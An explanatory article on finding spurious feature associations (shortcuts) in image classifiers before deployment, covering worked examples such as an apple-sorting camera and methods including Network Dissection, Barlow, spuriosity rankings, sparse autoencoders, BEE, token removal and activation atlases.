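# Finding brittle feature associations in vision networks before deployment

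## What an image classifier can learn wrongly, and why accuracy tests miss it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "bee" or "fly". Since about 2012, nearly all the good ones have been neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Developers judge a classifier mainly by its accuracy, which is the share of pictures it gets right in a test set that they kept out of training.

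High accuracy does not show that a network uses the right evidence. In photographs of skin lesions, sticking plasters appear mostly beside harmless lesions, so a network trained on such photographs can learn to treat a plaster as a sign that the lesion is harmless. A plaster next to a melanoma then makes the network more likely to classify the melanoma as harmless. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes the plaster example as well known. An auditor tries to find such faults before anyone relies on the network.

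### From pixels to a confidence

A vision network receives a digital photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, and processes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, applies a simple nonlinear step (often replacing negative values with zero) and passes on the results, called activations. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger things like fur or wheels. A convolutional network, such as the ResNet50 that much of the older research examined, combines neighbouring pixels first, then information from larger areas of the image in later layers. A vision transformer divides the image into small squares and can combine information from distant squares in its first layer.

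Both kinds of network end in much the same way. The penultimate layer summarises the whole picture as a list of activations, typically a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, and the final layer turns that list into one score per class. Pahde and colleagues write this as two functions applied in sequence. A feature extractor turns an image x into activations a(x), and a classifier head turns a(x) into an answer. If the network is split at the penultimate layer, the head receives only a(x), so two pictures that produce the same activations there get the same answer, however different they look to a person.

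The softmax formula then converts the scores into confidences, which are positive numbers that add up to 100%. The confidence in class k is exp(s_k) divided by the sum of exp(s_j) over all classes j, where s_k is the score of class k. Scores of 2 for "bee", 1 for "fly" and 0 for "wasp" give confidences of about 67%, 24% and 9%. These confidences are not measured chances of being right. Because they must add up to 100%, even a picture of a teapot would have 100% split among the three insects.

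During training, the network receives a labelled picture, computes its confidence in each class, and adjusts its weights to raise its confidence in the correct one. It is given only images and labels, with no account of what defines each class, so nothing specifies how it should reach the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, gives this as the first reason such faults arise.

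CLIP-type models learn from pairs of images and captions. The user supplies the classes as text, so there is no fixed list of them. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a model turns the image into one list of numbers and a piece of text into another, then scores the pair by cosine similarity, which measures how nearly the two lists point in the same direction. Vision-language models can also answer questions about an image in words.

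### A wrong lesson, followed from the data to the error

A feature is a property of an image, such as stripes, a wheel or a watermark, that a network represents internally and can use in its decision. Sometimes a single unit responds to the feature. But one unit may react to several unrelated things, so a feature often corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted combination of many units.

Suppose a packing plant wants a camera to sort apples into "sound" and "bruised". Staff photograph 5,000 apples of each kind. They photograph 4,900 of the sound apples on the grey conveyor belt and the other 100 on the blue tray of the inspection bench. For the bruised apples, they photograph 4,900 on the tray and 100 on the belt. The background therefore matches the label in 98% of the 10,000 pictures.

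The background colour and the label now form a spurious correlation, which is a statistical link in the data between a label and a feature that does not define it. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, says that an attribute a and a label y correlate when P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y). Here, half of all the apples are bruised, but 98% of those on blue are. The bruise itself also satisfies this inequality, so the definition must separate it from the background colour. *Navigating Shortcuts* does this by calling a correlation spurious only if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Relevance depends on the task, and the background colour would be relevant if the task were to identify which bench took the picture. The auditor therefore has to decide what the network ought to use before any measurement can show that it uses something else.

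A network may ignore a correlation in the data, so the correlation alone is not a fault in the network. *UNMASK* distinguishes the attributes that correlate with the label from those that a trained model relies on, which may be only a subset. A network that relies on a correlated attribute has learned a shortcut.

The network tends to learn the background first because a large blue area is easier to pick up than a faint brown mark. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes how the network then uses this cue to fit most examples correctly and confidently, so the training loss on those examples flattens out and little signal remains to make it learn the real feature. Under the standard loss, the gradient on the score of a picture's correct class is equal in size to one minus the network's confidence in that class. It is 0.5 at 50% confidence and 0.01 at 99%. Once the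 network is 99% confident on 9,800 apples from the background alone, the gradient from each is fifty times smaller than at the start. The 200 exceptions still produce large gradients, but a large network can memorise 200 pictures without learning what a bruise looks like.

According to *Navigating Shortcuts*, networks also tend to favour the shortcut when the relevant feature is the noisier of the two, and on some datasets they do so even when the shortcut is no easier to learn. Bruising would be the noisier feature, for example, if the staff often disagreed over faint bruises.

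The plant then replaces its grey belt with a blue one, and the network starts to reject undamaged apples. The network has learned a brittle feature association, a link between a feature and an output that holds in the training data but leads to wrong answers when the feature appears in another setting.

### Two points of accuracy

The plant had already tested the network on 1,000 photographs set aside at random from the same collection. The background matched the label in about 980 of them, so a network that uses only the background gets those right and the other 20 or so wrong. The table compares this network with a second one, which uses the bruises and is right 97% of the time on any background.

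| Setting | Background agrees with label | Accuracy, background only | Accuracy, bruises only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set drawn like the training set | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Background unrelated to the label | 50% | 50% | 97% |
| New blue belt, 5% of apples bruised | 5% | 5% | 97% |

The worse network scores higher on the test set, so a developer who picks the model with the highest test accuracy would ship it. *Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, Casper's 2024 MIT thesis, states more generally that test sets can fail to identify some problems and can reinforce others, including dataset biases.

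Real networks usually use both the cue and better evidence. If q is the share of pictures in which the cue agrees with the label, and the network's accuracy is A on those and B on the rest, then total accuracy is q × A + (1 − q) × B. When q is 0.98, lowering B from 100% to zero lowers total accuracy by only two points. A network with A at 99% and B at 40% scores 97.8% on that test set, but 69.5% on pictures where the cue agrees with the label only half the time.

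Researchers deliberately created this situation in Waterbirds, a 2020 dataset of cut-out birds placed on new backgrounds. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, while the test set divides each kind evenly between the two. Because the dataset's makers chose the cue, anyone can compute accuracy separately for the four pairings of bird and background and report the lowest, called the worst-group accuracy. Papers often weight the average accuracy by each group's share of the training data, so that it approximates accuracy on a test set with the same mix of groups. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) describes this convention. For ordinary training, *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (2022) reports an average accuracy of 97.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 63.7%.

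A few exceptions in the training data can make a large difference to accuracy. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained a ResNet50 on all 4,795 training pictures and got 93.6% accuracy on the evenly divided test set, with 74.9% in the worst group. When they trained it without the 240 pictures in which bird and background do not match, accuracy fell to 68.4% overall and 33.4% in the worst group. A real dataset may contain no such exceptions, and a test set drawn the same way would then contain none either.

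Newer and larger models do not solve the problem, though the evidence on them is harder to interpret. Roder and Schweighofer also tested three models without training them on Waterbirds. CLIP reached 60.0% accuracy overall and 31.5% in the worst group. SAM 3, a model built to outline objects in pictures, reached 64.1% and 38.0%. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL reached 86.5% and 70.6%, even when prompted to ignore the background. Because the task has only two classes, the low overall scores of CLIP and SAM 3 suggest that they are poor at telling these birds apart, so their gaps are weak evidence of a shortcut. Qwen3-VL's gap is stronger evidence because its overall accuracy is much higher.

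Whether vision transformers are more prone to learning shortcuts than convolutional networks depends on the experiment, so architecture alone is a poor guide to whether a network needs an audit. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) added a small white square to each picture, in a different place for each class. All their networks scored almost perfectly on test pictures with the square and much worse without it, and the transformers did worst without it. But the datasets were small, such as handwritten digits, and the square's position always matched the label, so nothing in the training data favored the digit over the square. On ImageNet, the collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes that dominated the older research, *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) found that more accurate models tended to be less vulnerable to spurious features,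 and that training on a larger dataset first could help.

Testing on pictures from other sources helps somewhat. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reported that ImageNet models fell well below their expected accuracy on seven sets of naturally different photographs, and that CLIP narrowed the gap by up to 75%. An auditor can see from such a drop that something is wrong, but not what. Worst-group accuracy points to the cause only when somebody has already thought of the cue and labelled the pictures for it, and the packing plant had not recorded background colour.

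### Biased data and merged features

The apple network went wrong because of a bias in its data. *Navigating Shortcuts* divides such biases by where they come from. Some exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time on water than other birds do. Others come from how people collected the pictures, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. In both cases, a careful count of the training data could in principle reveal the link between the feature and the label.

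A second kind of bug may not show up in any such count. The network may produce nearly the same activations for two features that a person would distinguish, and the classifier head then cannot separate them. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, report both kinds in one ImageNet classifier. They attribute one error, classifying an envelope as a carton when a cat is present, to biased data. They attribute two others, equating black and white birds with killer whales and parallel lines with spatulas, to the network's internal representations. They rightly write "presumably", because nobody traced these errors back to the training images. Black and white patches do occur with killer whales in photographs, so the two explanations can overlap.

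The separation is clearer in CLIP. Dreyer and colleagues found over 220 failure cases, some caused by spurious visual correlations and others by ambiguous words such as "crane", which matches both the bird and the machine. Classifying by text handled spurious correlations better than a simple classifier trained on CLIP's image activations, but handled ambiguity significantly worse. So a remedy for one kind of bug may not fix the other. More pictures of sound apples on blue trays would probably help the packing plant, but more pictures would not make the word "crane" less ambiguous.

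### The proposal, and what an audit has to deliver

Interpretability tools, which are methods for finding out what a network represents and what drives its outputs, may help identify associations to test for when the test set doesn't reveal them. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021, revised 2022), Casper, Nadeau and colleagues used an image generator to produce patches that fool a classifier through features a person can describe. They claimed that such images support tools that help "diagnose brittle feature associations". Patches that made the classifier mistake bees for flies showed coloured circles, so the team guessed that a traffic light might have the same effect. When they pasted one into a photograph of a bee, the classifier went from labelling it "bee" with 55% confidence to labelling it "fly" with 97% confidence.

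The paper stresses that interpretations are easy to produce and that a plausible one can still be false, so it tests an interpretation by using it to predict a mistake on natural images. It also calls its own evaluation a proof of concept. Not every association a tool finds is a bug. The paper's tool found a harmless link between barber-pole stripes and "barbershop", and a problematic one between a particular type of skin and "bikini".

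Later work also identifies suspect associations first and then tests them. *UNMASK* looks for correlations in the data, then checks whether the model causally relies on them. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) maps suspect image regions for a trained vision model, then tests whether intervening on those regions changes the model's performance. An audit before release has five steps.

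1. Find suspects, in existing images or in generated ones. The product is a statement that could turn out false and that names the feature, the source class (the true class of the image) and the target class (the wrong answer expected). "A blue background makes the network call a sound apple bruised" will do. "The network looks at the background" will not.

2. Test each suspect with targeted probes, images made for that one suspicion. The product is a success rate: the share of probed images given the target class, minus the share of the same images given that class before the change. If the network calls 2 of 50 sound apples bruised on grey and 41 of the same 50 on blue, the success rate is 82% minus 4%, or 78 points. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses a controlled version of this design, in which the network learns to link a patch with dogs and the experimenters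 then put the patch on ships.

3. Show that the suspected feature causes the failure. An edit changes more than one thing, since a pasted object also hides part of the picture and adds hard edges. Casper and Hariharan's team met a version of the problem when they looked for pictures that turn one breed of dog, the redbone, into another, the vizsla. The pictures they found shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and inspection could not settle which of these mattered. This step has to deliver comparisons that rule out the rival explanations, along with some estimate of how often the feature will turn up in that setting in use.

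4. Measure what the tools miss. Testers plant bugs in a network on purpose and count how many an auditor finds. Without that figure, an audit that reports no faults could mean a sound network or a weak tool.

5. Decide whether to repair, restrict, release or hold back the network, and test again after any repair. Pahde and colleagues build this into a cycle that ends with a fresh evaluation of the corrected model, which has to show that the shortcut has weakened and that accuracy on ordinary images has survived.

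## Finding suspect associations in images already at hand

An auditor who has the trained network and a set of labelled images can look for suspect associations without making new images. Some methods name features automatically, while others pick out a handful of images and leave a person to name what they share. The methods also differ in what labels they need and whether the network must already have made mistakes. They produce suspicions, such as "graffiti pushes this network towards 'freight car'", which the auditor still has to test.

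### Labelling the network's units

Suppose one unit in the packing plant's network responds to blue surfaces, and the final layer gives that unit a large positive weight for "bruised". The association between blue surfaces and "bruised" is then a suspect. The auditor can read the weight directly from the network, so most of the work is finding out what the unit responds to.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated that step for convolutional networks. They compiled a dataset called Broden, whose labels mark which pixels show which of more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, textures and colours. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) gives its size as 60,000 images. A convolutional unit produces a coarse map of how strongly it responds at each position in an image. Bau and colleagues ran the Broden images through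 the network and set a threshold for each unit that only 0.5% of positions exceeded. They then enlarged the maps to the size of the labels, which gave them a mask of the pixels where the unit responds strongly. They scored every pairing of unit and concept by intersection over union:

IoU = (pixels in both masks) / (pixels in at least one mask), with both counts summed over the dataset.

If a unit's mask covers 1,000 pixels, the labels for "wheel" cover 2,000, and 300 pixels lie in both, the IoU is 300 / 2,700, or 0.11. The unit gets the label of the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU is above 0.04.

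That is a low bar, because two masks of equal size that score 0.04 overlap by only about 8% of their area. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the threshold for this reason, and adds that a label does not show whether the unit acts as a detector of that concept in the network's prediction. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold changed the number of labelled units but not how the networks ranked. That is a fair defence of the method for comparing networks, but the criticism matters more here because an auditor needs to trust a particular label.

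Bau and colleagues also checked the automatic labels by showing human raters 15 image patches per unit and asking whether a phrase described most of them. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of human-written labels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early network. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, respectively.

The method takes little compute because it needs no training, only one pass of each image through the network. Most of the work is in labelling the pixels. A unit that responds to something missing from Broden will score badly, however clear its meaning, so an auditor worried about photographers' signatures would first have to add labelled signatures to the dataset.

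Two later methods are less limited by this vocabulary. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) searched for logical combinations of the same concepts, such as "water or river, but not blue", that match a unit's mask better than any single concept does. They also used the results to design copy/paste attacks. MILAN (Hernandez et al., 2022) generates a short phrase for each unit by searching for words specifically associated with the image regions where the unit is active. It needs no fixed list of concepts, but the auditor then depends on what the describing model has learned to mention.

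### Starting from the failures

A ResNet50 has 2,048 units in its penultimate layer alone, so an auditor with a label for every unit still has to decide which ones to worry about. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2021) uses the network's mistakes to choose them. Its method, Barlow, takes features from a network that has had adversarial training, which is training on images altered slightly in whatever way most increases the error. People usually find the units of such a network easier to recognise in visualisations. If the audited network is a different one, the features describe the images but not necessarily anything that network computes.

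The auditor first groups the images, either by true class (to study what the network misses) or by the network's answer (to study false alarms). Within each group, Barlow keeps the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the answer was wrong. It then fits a decision tree, at most three levels deep, that predicts failure from those features. Each branch is a rule such as "feature 1456 is below 0.36", with an error rate and a coverage, which is the share of the group's errors that fall under the rule. A person names the feature by looking at the six images that activate it most, heatmaps of where it responds, and copies of those images altered to amplify it.

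A standard ResNet50 misclassified 30.9% of ImageNet's purse images. When one feature was weak, it misclassified 41.8%, and those images accounted for 64% of all the purse errors. These figures imply an error rate of about 21% when the feature was strong. Visualisations of the feature showed buckles. Because many purses have buckles, Singla and colleagues call this an overemphasised feature, meaning one that belongs to the class but that the network relies on too heavily. They reserve "spurious" for features with no causal tie to the class, such as greenery around a monastery, whose absence was associated with a 25-point rise in the error rate.

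Fourteen machine learning practitioners at Microsoft tried the method on two groups of images each. All could describe the features in at least one group, and ten could in both. One remarked that the network was using the same features for zebra patterns and spatulas. This resembles the link between parallel lines and spatulas that Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell later found with a different method.

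Singla and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational. Purses without buckles might also be softer or smaller, or more often photographed in someone's hand, and any of these could be the real reason for the errors. Barlow also needs many errors to work with, so the team used ImageNet's training images, which number about 1,300 per class, instead of the validation set, which has only 50 per class.

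### Ranking features by class

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, also use an adversarially trained network, but look for features that matter to a class whether or not they are associated with errors. For each class, they select the five penultimate-layer features that contribute most to the class score on average, based on each feature's typical activation and its weight in the final layer. A person then looks at the five images that activate each feature most, along with heatmaps and versions of the images that amplify the feature, and judges whether the feature is core or spurious for that class. A feature that responds to flowers, for example, is core for "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly".

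Across ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this gave 5,000 class-feature pairs. The annotators judged 630 of them spurious, in 357 classes. The team also checked whether each heatmap highlighted the same cue in other images with high activation, and it did for 95.3% of the pairs.

The next step sorts the images of each class by how strongly the spurious cues appear in them:

spuriosity of image x for class c = the average, over the features i judged spurious for c, of (r_i(x) − μ_ic) / σ_ic

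Here r_i(x) is the activation of feature i on the image, and μ_ic and σ_ic are the mean and standard deviation of that activation over the class. If a class has two spurious features, and an image is two standard deviations above average on one and average on the other, its spuriosity is 1. In the otter ranking, otters on land are at the bottom and otters in rippling water are at the top. The difference in accuracy between the two ends of the ranking is the "spurious gap".

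Wang and colleagues measured this gap for 89 models, and every one did worse on the low-spuriosity images. CLIP showed the most bias and adversarially trained models the least. The gaps for individual classes were also highly correlated across models, so the team concludes that bias depends far more on the training data than on the training method. If that's right, an auditor can reuse one network's list of suspects on another network trained on the same data.

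In some classes, models instead did worse when the cue was present. The team attributes this to cues that are even more strongly associated with another class. Many of these images were mislabeled or showed several objects, so the ranking also helps find bad data.

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, but Wang and colleagues found that an auditor can often skip it. They took a robust network already trained on ImageNet and fitted only a new final layer to the new dataset, which takes minutes. On Waterbirds, this method recovered the background features. On a hair-colour task built from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, it found features that respond to faces and skin colour instead of hair. The team believes nobody had reported this racial bias before.

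The method's main gap is that human annotators review only the five top-ranked features for each class. They would miss a shortcut ranked sixth, so the 643 ImageNet classes in which they found no spurious feature may still have one.

### Sparse autoencoders

Looking at single units made sense for AlexNet. When Bau and colleagues mixed the 256 units of one layer by a random rotation, which loses no information, the number of distinct concepts they could detect fell by 80%. Vision transformers are harder. According to *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), their units respond to several unrelated things more often than those of convolutional networks do. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these. It is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large set. The version in this paper works as follows:

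z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The list x holds the layer's activations. The matrix W_enc turns it into a list of candidate features, and TopK keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero. The matrix W_dec then uses those k features to produce x̂, an approximation of the original activations. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset b_pre to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Because only k features can be active at once, each has to capture a useful part of the image by itself, ideally one that a person can recognise.

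The team trained autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers, including CLIP's image encoder, and labelled 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all. In a blind comparison, both the team and 16 people from outside the field found the features easier to interpret than raw units in every layer. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret, and some seemed to represent things like the gap between two objects. The team accepted autoencoders that left up to 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained, so a shortcut could also be in the part that no feature captures.

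To find suspect associations, the residual replacement model traces which features led to a given answer. It links each feature u in one layer to features d in the next, and estimates each link's importance by multiplying three quantities: how much the class score changes with d, how much d changes with u, and how far u is from its median value. The search starts with the most important features in the last layer and works backwards, taking a few seconds per image.

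In a picture of a freight car, the team traced a "freight car" feature back to three earlier ones, which it labelled graffiti, container and wheel. Graffiti is common on freight cars in ImageNet but doesn't make something a freight car. The team did the same for seven classes that earlier work had linked to spurious features, using one image per class, and then switched off the spurious feature it found. The table compares the result with SpuFix, a correction method from *Spurious Features Everywhere* that analyses all the training images of a class.

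| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original vision transformer | 84.9% | 0.854 |
| One spurious feature switched off | 84.8% | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 84.8% | 0.917 |

The AUC here is the chance that the network gives a higher "freight car" score to a random picture of a freight car than to a random picture of graffiti with no freight car. Switching off one feature achieved about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement. Because the team changed the network and saw the confusion shrink, this is good evidence that the network relied on these features. It is weaker evidence that the method can discover shortcuts, because the team knew in advance which seven classes had them. The accuracy figure is also a coarse check for damage. A drop of 0.1 points on 50,000 validation images is about 50 pictures. If all of them came from the seven edited classes, which have about 350 validation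 images in total, one in seven images in those classes would be newly misclassified.

Labelling thousands of features by hand is slow, so some researchers have tried to automate it. SemanticLens, which Dreyer, Berend and colleagues presented in 2025, places a network's internal components in the embedding space of a model such as CLIP, so that an auditor can search for them with words. Its developers used it to audit a melanoma classifier against the ABCDE rule, doctors' checklist for moles (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution). *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* argues that methods of this kind depend on a vocabulary fixed in advance and struggle with concepts too subtle for CLIP. An odd artefact from one hospital's scanner could easily be too subtle.

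### When the data contain no exceptions

If the packing plant's staff had photographed every sound apple on grey and every bruised one on blue, a network that used only the background would have made no mistakes for Barlow to analyse.

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2026) presents a method for this case called BEE. It relies on CLIP-type models, which place images and text in the same space. The auditor adds a linear classifier on top of the model and sets each class's starting weights to the embedding of its name, such as "fire truck". Training on the labelled images then moves these weights. If firefighters appear in many of the fire truck pictures, the weights for "fire truck" will also tend to move towards the embedding of "firemen".

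To find out where the weights have gone, BEE needs a list of candidate concepts. A captioning model describes the training images, a keyword extractor picks phrases from the captions, and a language model removes every phrase that relates to one of the classes. The score of a remaining concept c for class k is

s(k, c) = w_k · M(c) − min over all classes j of w_j · M(c)

where w_k is the trained weight vector of class k and M(c) is the embedding of the concept. BEE ranks the concepts for each class and cuts the list where the curve of scores bends most sharply.

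Subtracting the lowest similarity makes this a fairly loose test. Suppose a concept has similarities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.05 with three classes. It scores 0.25 for the first class and 0.23 for the second, so it can become a suspect for both. The version described on the bit-ml project page instead subtracts the highest similarity among the other classes, which would give 0.02 and −0.02. An auditor who implements BEE should know which version they are using, because the second would produce a much shorter list of suspects.

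Păduraru and colleagues tested three of the suspect associations on a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet. For each, they used an image generator to make 1,000 pictures of an animal alone and 1,000 of the same kind of animal with the suspected concept, then verified the pictures by hand. The model never predicted the suspected wrong class for the pictures of the animal alone.

| Animal | Added concept | Correct, animal alone | Correct, with concept | Suspected wrong answer, with concept |
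|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100.0% | 5.3% | Fire truck, 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | Crossword, 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |

In the peafowl row, nearly every error went to the class that BEE had predicted. In the other two rows, the network assigned more than half of the pictures with the added concept to some third class. Something else about those scenes must also have caused errors, perhaps the smaller or partly hidden dog. Shrimp look rather like small lobsters, so that association may come from merged features and not from what appears together in the training data. Three chosen examples can't show what share of BEE's full list would be confirmed by testing.

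Other ImageNet networks also did worse on the firemen pictures. All those compared recognised the peafowl every time when it was alone, but with firemen present a ResNet50 was right 30.1% of the time, the vision transformer ViT-L/16 55.9% and Swin-B, another transformer, 81.5%. Păduraru and colleagues take this as a sign that the association comes mainly from ImageNet and not from CLIP's own training.

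BEE was also tested on a Waterbirds training set with every mismatched bird removed, which left no exceptions to the shortcut. Penalising the classifier for using the concepts BEE had named raised its worst-group accuracy from 43.2% to 57.9%. Penalising random unrelated concepts raised it only to 46.6%, so the names did carry information about the shortcut. On the CelebA hair-colour task, the same procedure gained less than one point.

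BEE needs little compute. Preparing ImageNet took 12 hours on consumer graphics cards, and each additional model took about two minutes. Because BEE relies on captions, it can't flag a cue that the captioning model leaves out, such as a faint watermark.

### Removing one square at a time

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs neither words nor exceptions. A standard vision transformer converts each of an image's 196 squares into a list of numbers called a token. The method deletes one token, runs the network again, and records how far the confidence in the correct class falls. Doing this for every token takes 197 runs per image, including the original, and produces an attribution map of each token's influence.

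Deleting squares instead of covering them avoids adding grey patches, which are themselves unusual in photographs. When the team covered parts of a corgi, a ResNet50 classified it as a doormat. A transformer allows deletion because it can process a shorter list of tokens, whereas a convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels.

The method then compares the map with a hand-drawn box around the object. The main measure, M-TSI, divides the influence of the strongest token outside the box by that of the strongest token inside it. A value above 1 means the most influential token lies outside the box. A second measure, A-TSI, uses the average influence outside and inside the box.

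Kang and colleagues applied both measures to about 38,800 ImageNet validation images and three vision transformers with the same architecture but different training. On images that all three classified correctly, the mean M-TSI was 0.64 for the network trained on labels, 0.68 for one trained to fill in missing parts of images (MAE), and 0.35 for DINO, which also learned without labels. On images that at least one network got wrong, the means were 0.94, 0.84 and 0.83. The team concludes that correctly classified images contain fewer spurious features, but its figures only partly support this. For objects that fill most of the picture, the label-trained network had a higher M-TSI on the correct images than on the others (0.51 against 0.39). A-TSI was also higher on the correct images for two of the three networks.

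The method is more useful for picking out individual images and classes, including ones the network gets right. It flagged photographs in which the most influential squares lay on a watermark. Among correctly classified images, the label-trained network had its highest class averages on "space bar" (4.99), "puck" (3.84) and "ping-pong ball" (3.35). All three are tiny objects, and ImageNet's pictures of space bars look almost the same as its pictures of typewriter keyboards, so the box gives the network little information for identifying the object. After looking at several hundred high-scoring images, Kang and colleagues also attributed high scores to badly drawn boxes and to people in sports photographs. A person therefore needs to look at a high-scoring image before treating it as suspect. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the scores against known spurious correlations.

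In a case study on mammograms, the same maps showed that networks gave weight to chest fat outside the breast in some images. The method works well on cues like these because they are confined to one place. A blue tray would be much harder to detect because deleting one blue square leaves dozens of others. The network's confidence would barely change, so every background token would seem unimportant.

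### Why not just inspect the errors?

An auditor who has labelled images could skip all of these methods and look at the pictures the network gets wrong. This would work at the packing plant, because each of the 20 or so mistakes on the test photographs would show a sound apple on blue or a bruised apple on grey. Most people would spot the pattern in a few minutes.

Păduraru and colleagues reply that this works only if the held-out images contain counterexamples. In their introduction, they accept that benchmarks like Waterbirds contain them, but argue that ordinary datasets rarely do. ImageNet has about 50 validation images per class, so these are unlikely to include a peafowl standing next to firemen.

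Looking only at the errors can also mislead an auditor, who has to compare them with the correct answers to see how much a feature matters. In Barlow's purse example, 64% of the misclassified purses had a weak buckle feature, but the published figures imply that about 47% of all the purse images did too.

Inspecting the errors is still the right place to start, because it takes almost no work. If there are enough errors in each class, Barlow adds the comparison that inspection lacks. If there are few errors and the test images come from the same collection as the training images, the low count is weak evidence that the network has no shortcuts, and BEE or a spuriosity ranking is a better choice. BEE suits cues that a caption would mention, while a spuriosity ranking can also catch cues that are easier to recognise than to describe. For small local marks like watermarks or scanner tags, token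 removal is the most direct method if the network is a vision transformer and someone has drawn boxes around the objects. Sparse autoencoders take the most work and are worth it mainly when the auditor wants to switch a feature off inside the network. An auditor who can see only the network's answers can still use Barlow, because Barlow gets its features from a separate network.

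## Generating images that expose suspect associations

Searching existing photographs can only reveal associations with features that appear in them. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about dataset-based tools in general. A larger collection helps only to a limited extent because objects can be combined in so many ways. A thousand kinds of object form about 500,000 pairs, so at one pair per photograph, ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would cover a tenth of them. An auditor can instead choose a network response, such as a particular wrong answer, and have a program construct an image that produces it.

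### Images that excite a unit or a class

Feature visualization generates an image that strongly activates a single unit. The program starts with random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, and changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation. It repeats the last two steps many times. According to *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), this method helps to separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. Photographs of fur usually show eyes and noses too, but an image optimised for a unit that responds only to fur doesn't have to include them.

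A single generated image can still mislead. The image for one unit contained eyes and curved edges, and looked like the top of a dog's head. The team then generated several images for that unit, with a penalty for similarity between them. Some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded to fur texture in general. The photographs that activated the unit were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars.

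The auditor can also optimise an image to raise either a class's score or the network's confidence in that class. Confidence is a poor target because it also rises when other classes' scores fall. In the earlier example, with scores of 2 for "bee", 1 for "fly" and 0 for "wasp", lowering the bee score to −5 raises the confidence in "fly" from 24% to 73%, even though the image contains no more evidence of a fly. Olah and colleagues got better-looking images from the scores, though they aren't sure this is the reason.

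Without further constraints, the method mostly produces fine-grained noise that excites the network but means nothing to a person. Researchers use three main remedies:

- They penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, which also removes some genuine edges.
- They shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes remain.
- They have an image generator make the picture, and optimise the generator's inputs instead of the pixels.

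A generator gives the most realistic images, but *Feature Visualization* warns that it may be unclear which parts of an image came from the network under study and which came from the generator.

### Activation atlases

An auditor who visualises units one at a time has thousands of images to inspect and may still miss features that involve several units. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) instead visualised common combinations of activations. They ran a million ImageNet training images through InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014, and recorded the activations at one random position in each image. They used a program called UMAP to arrange these sets of activations on a flat map, with similar ones close together. They then laid a grid over the map, averaged the activations in each cell, and used feature visualisation to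 draw an icon for each average. They also estimated how much each average raises or lowers the score of every class.

To look for errors, the team compared two similar classes at a time and arranged the icons by how much more they favoured one class than the other. One icon that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" resembled the red stitching on a baseball. The same combination of activations apparently represented both the stitching and the shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When the team pasted a small baseball into a picture of a grey whale, the network's answer changed to "great white shark", and with a larger baseball it changed to "baseball".

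Other comparisons gave the team more objects to try. A shiny metal icon favoured "scuba diver" over "snorkel", but it also counted strongly towards "steam locomotive", so the network seemed to be using a locomotive feature to recognise air tanks. Like the baseball, this looks like a case of merged features. Noodles favoured "wok" over "frying pan", probably because more of the training pictures of woks contained noodles, so that association looks like a result of biased data.

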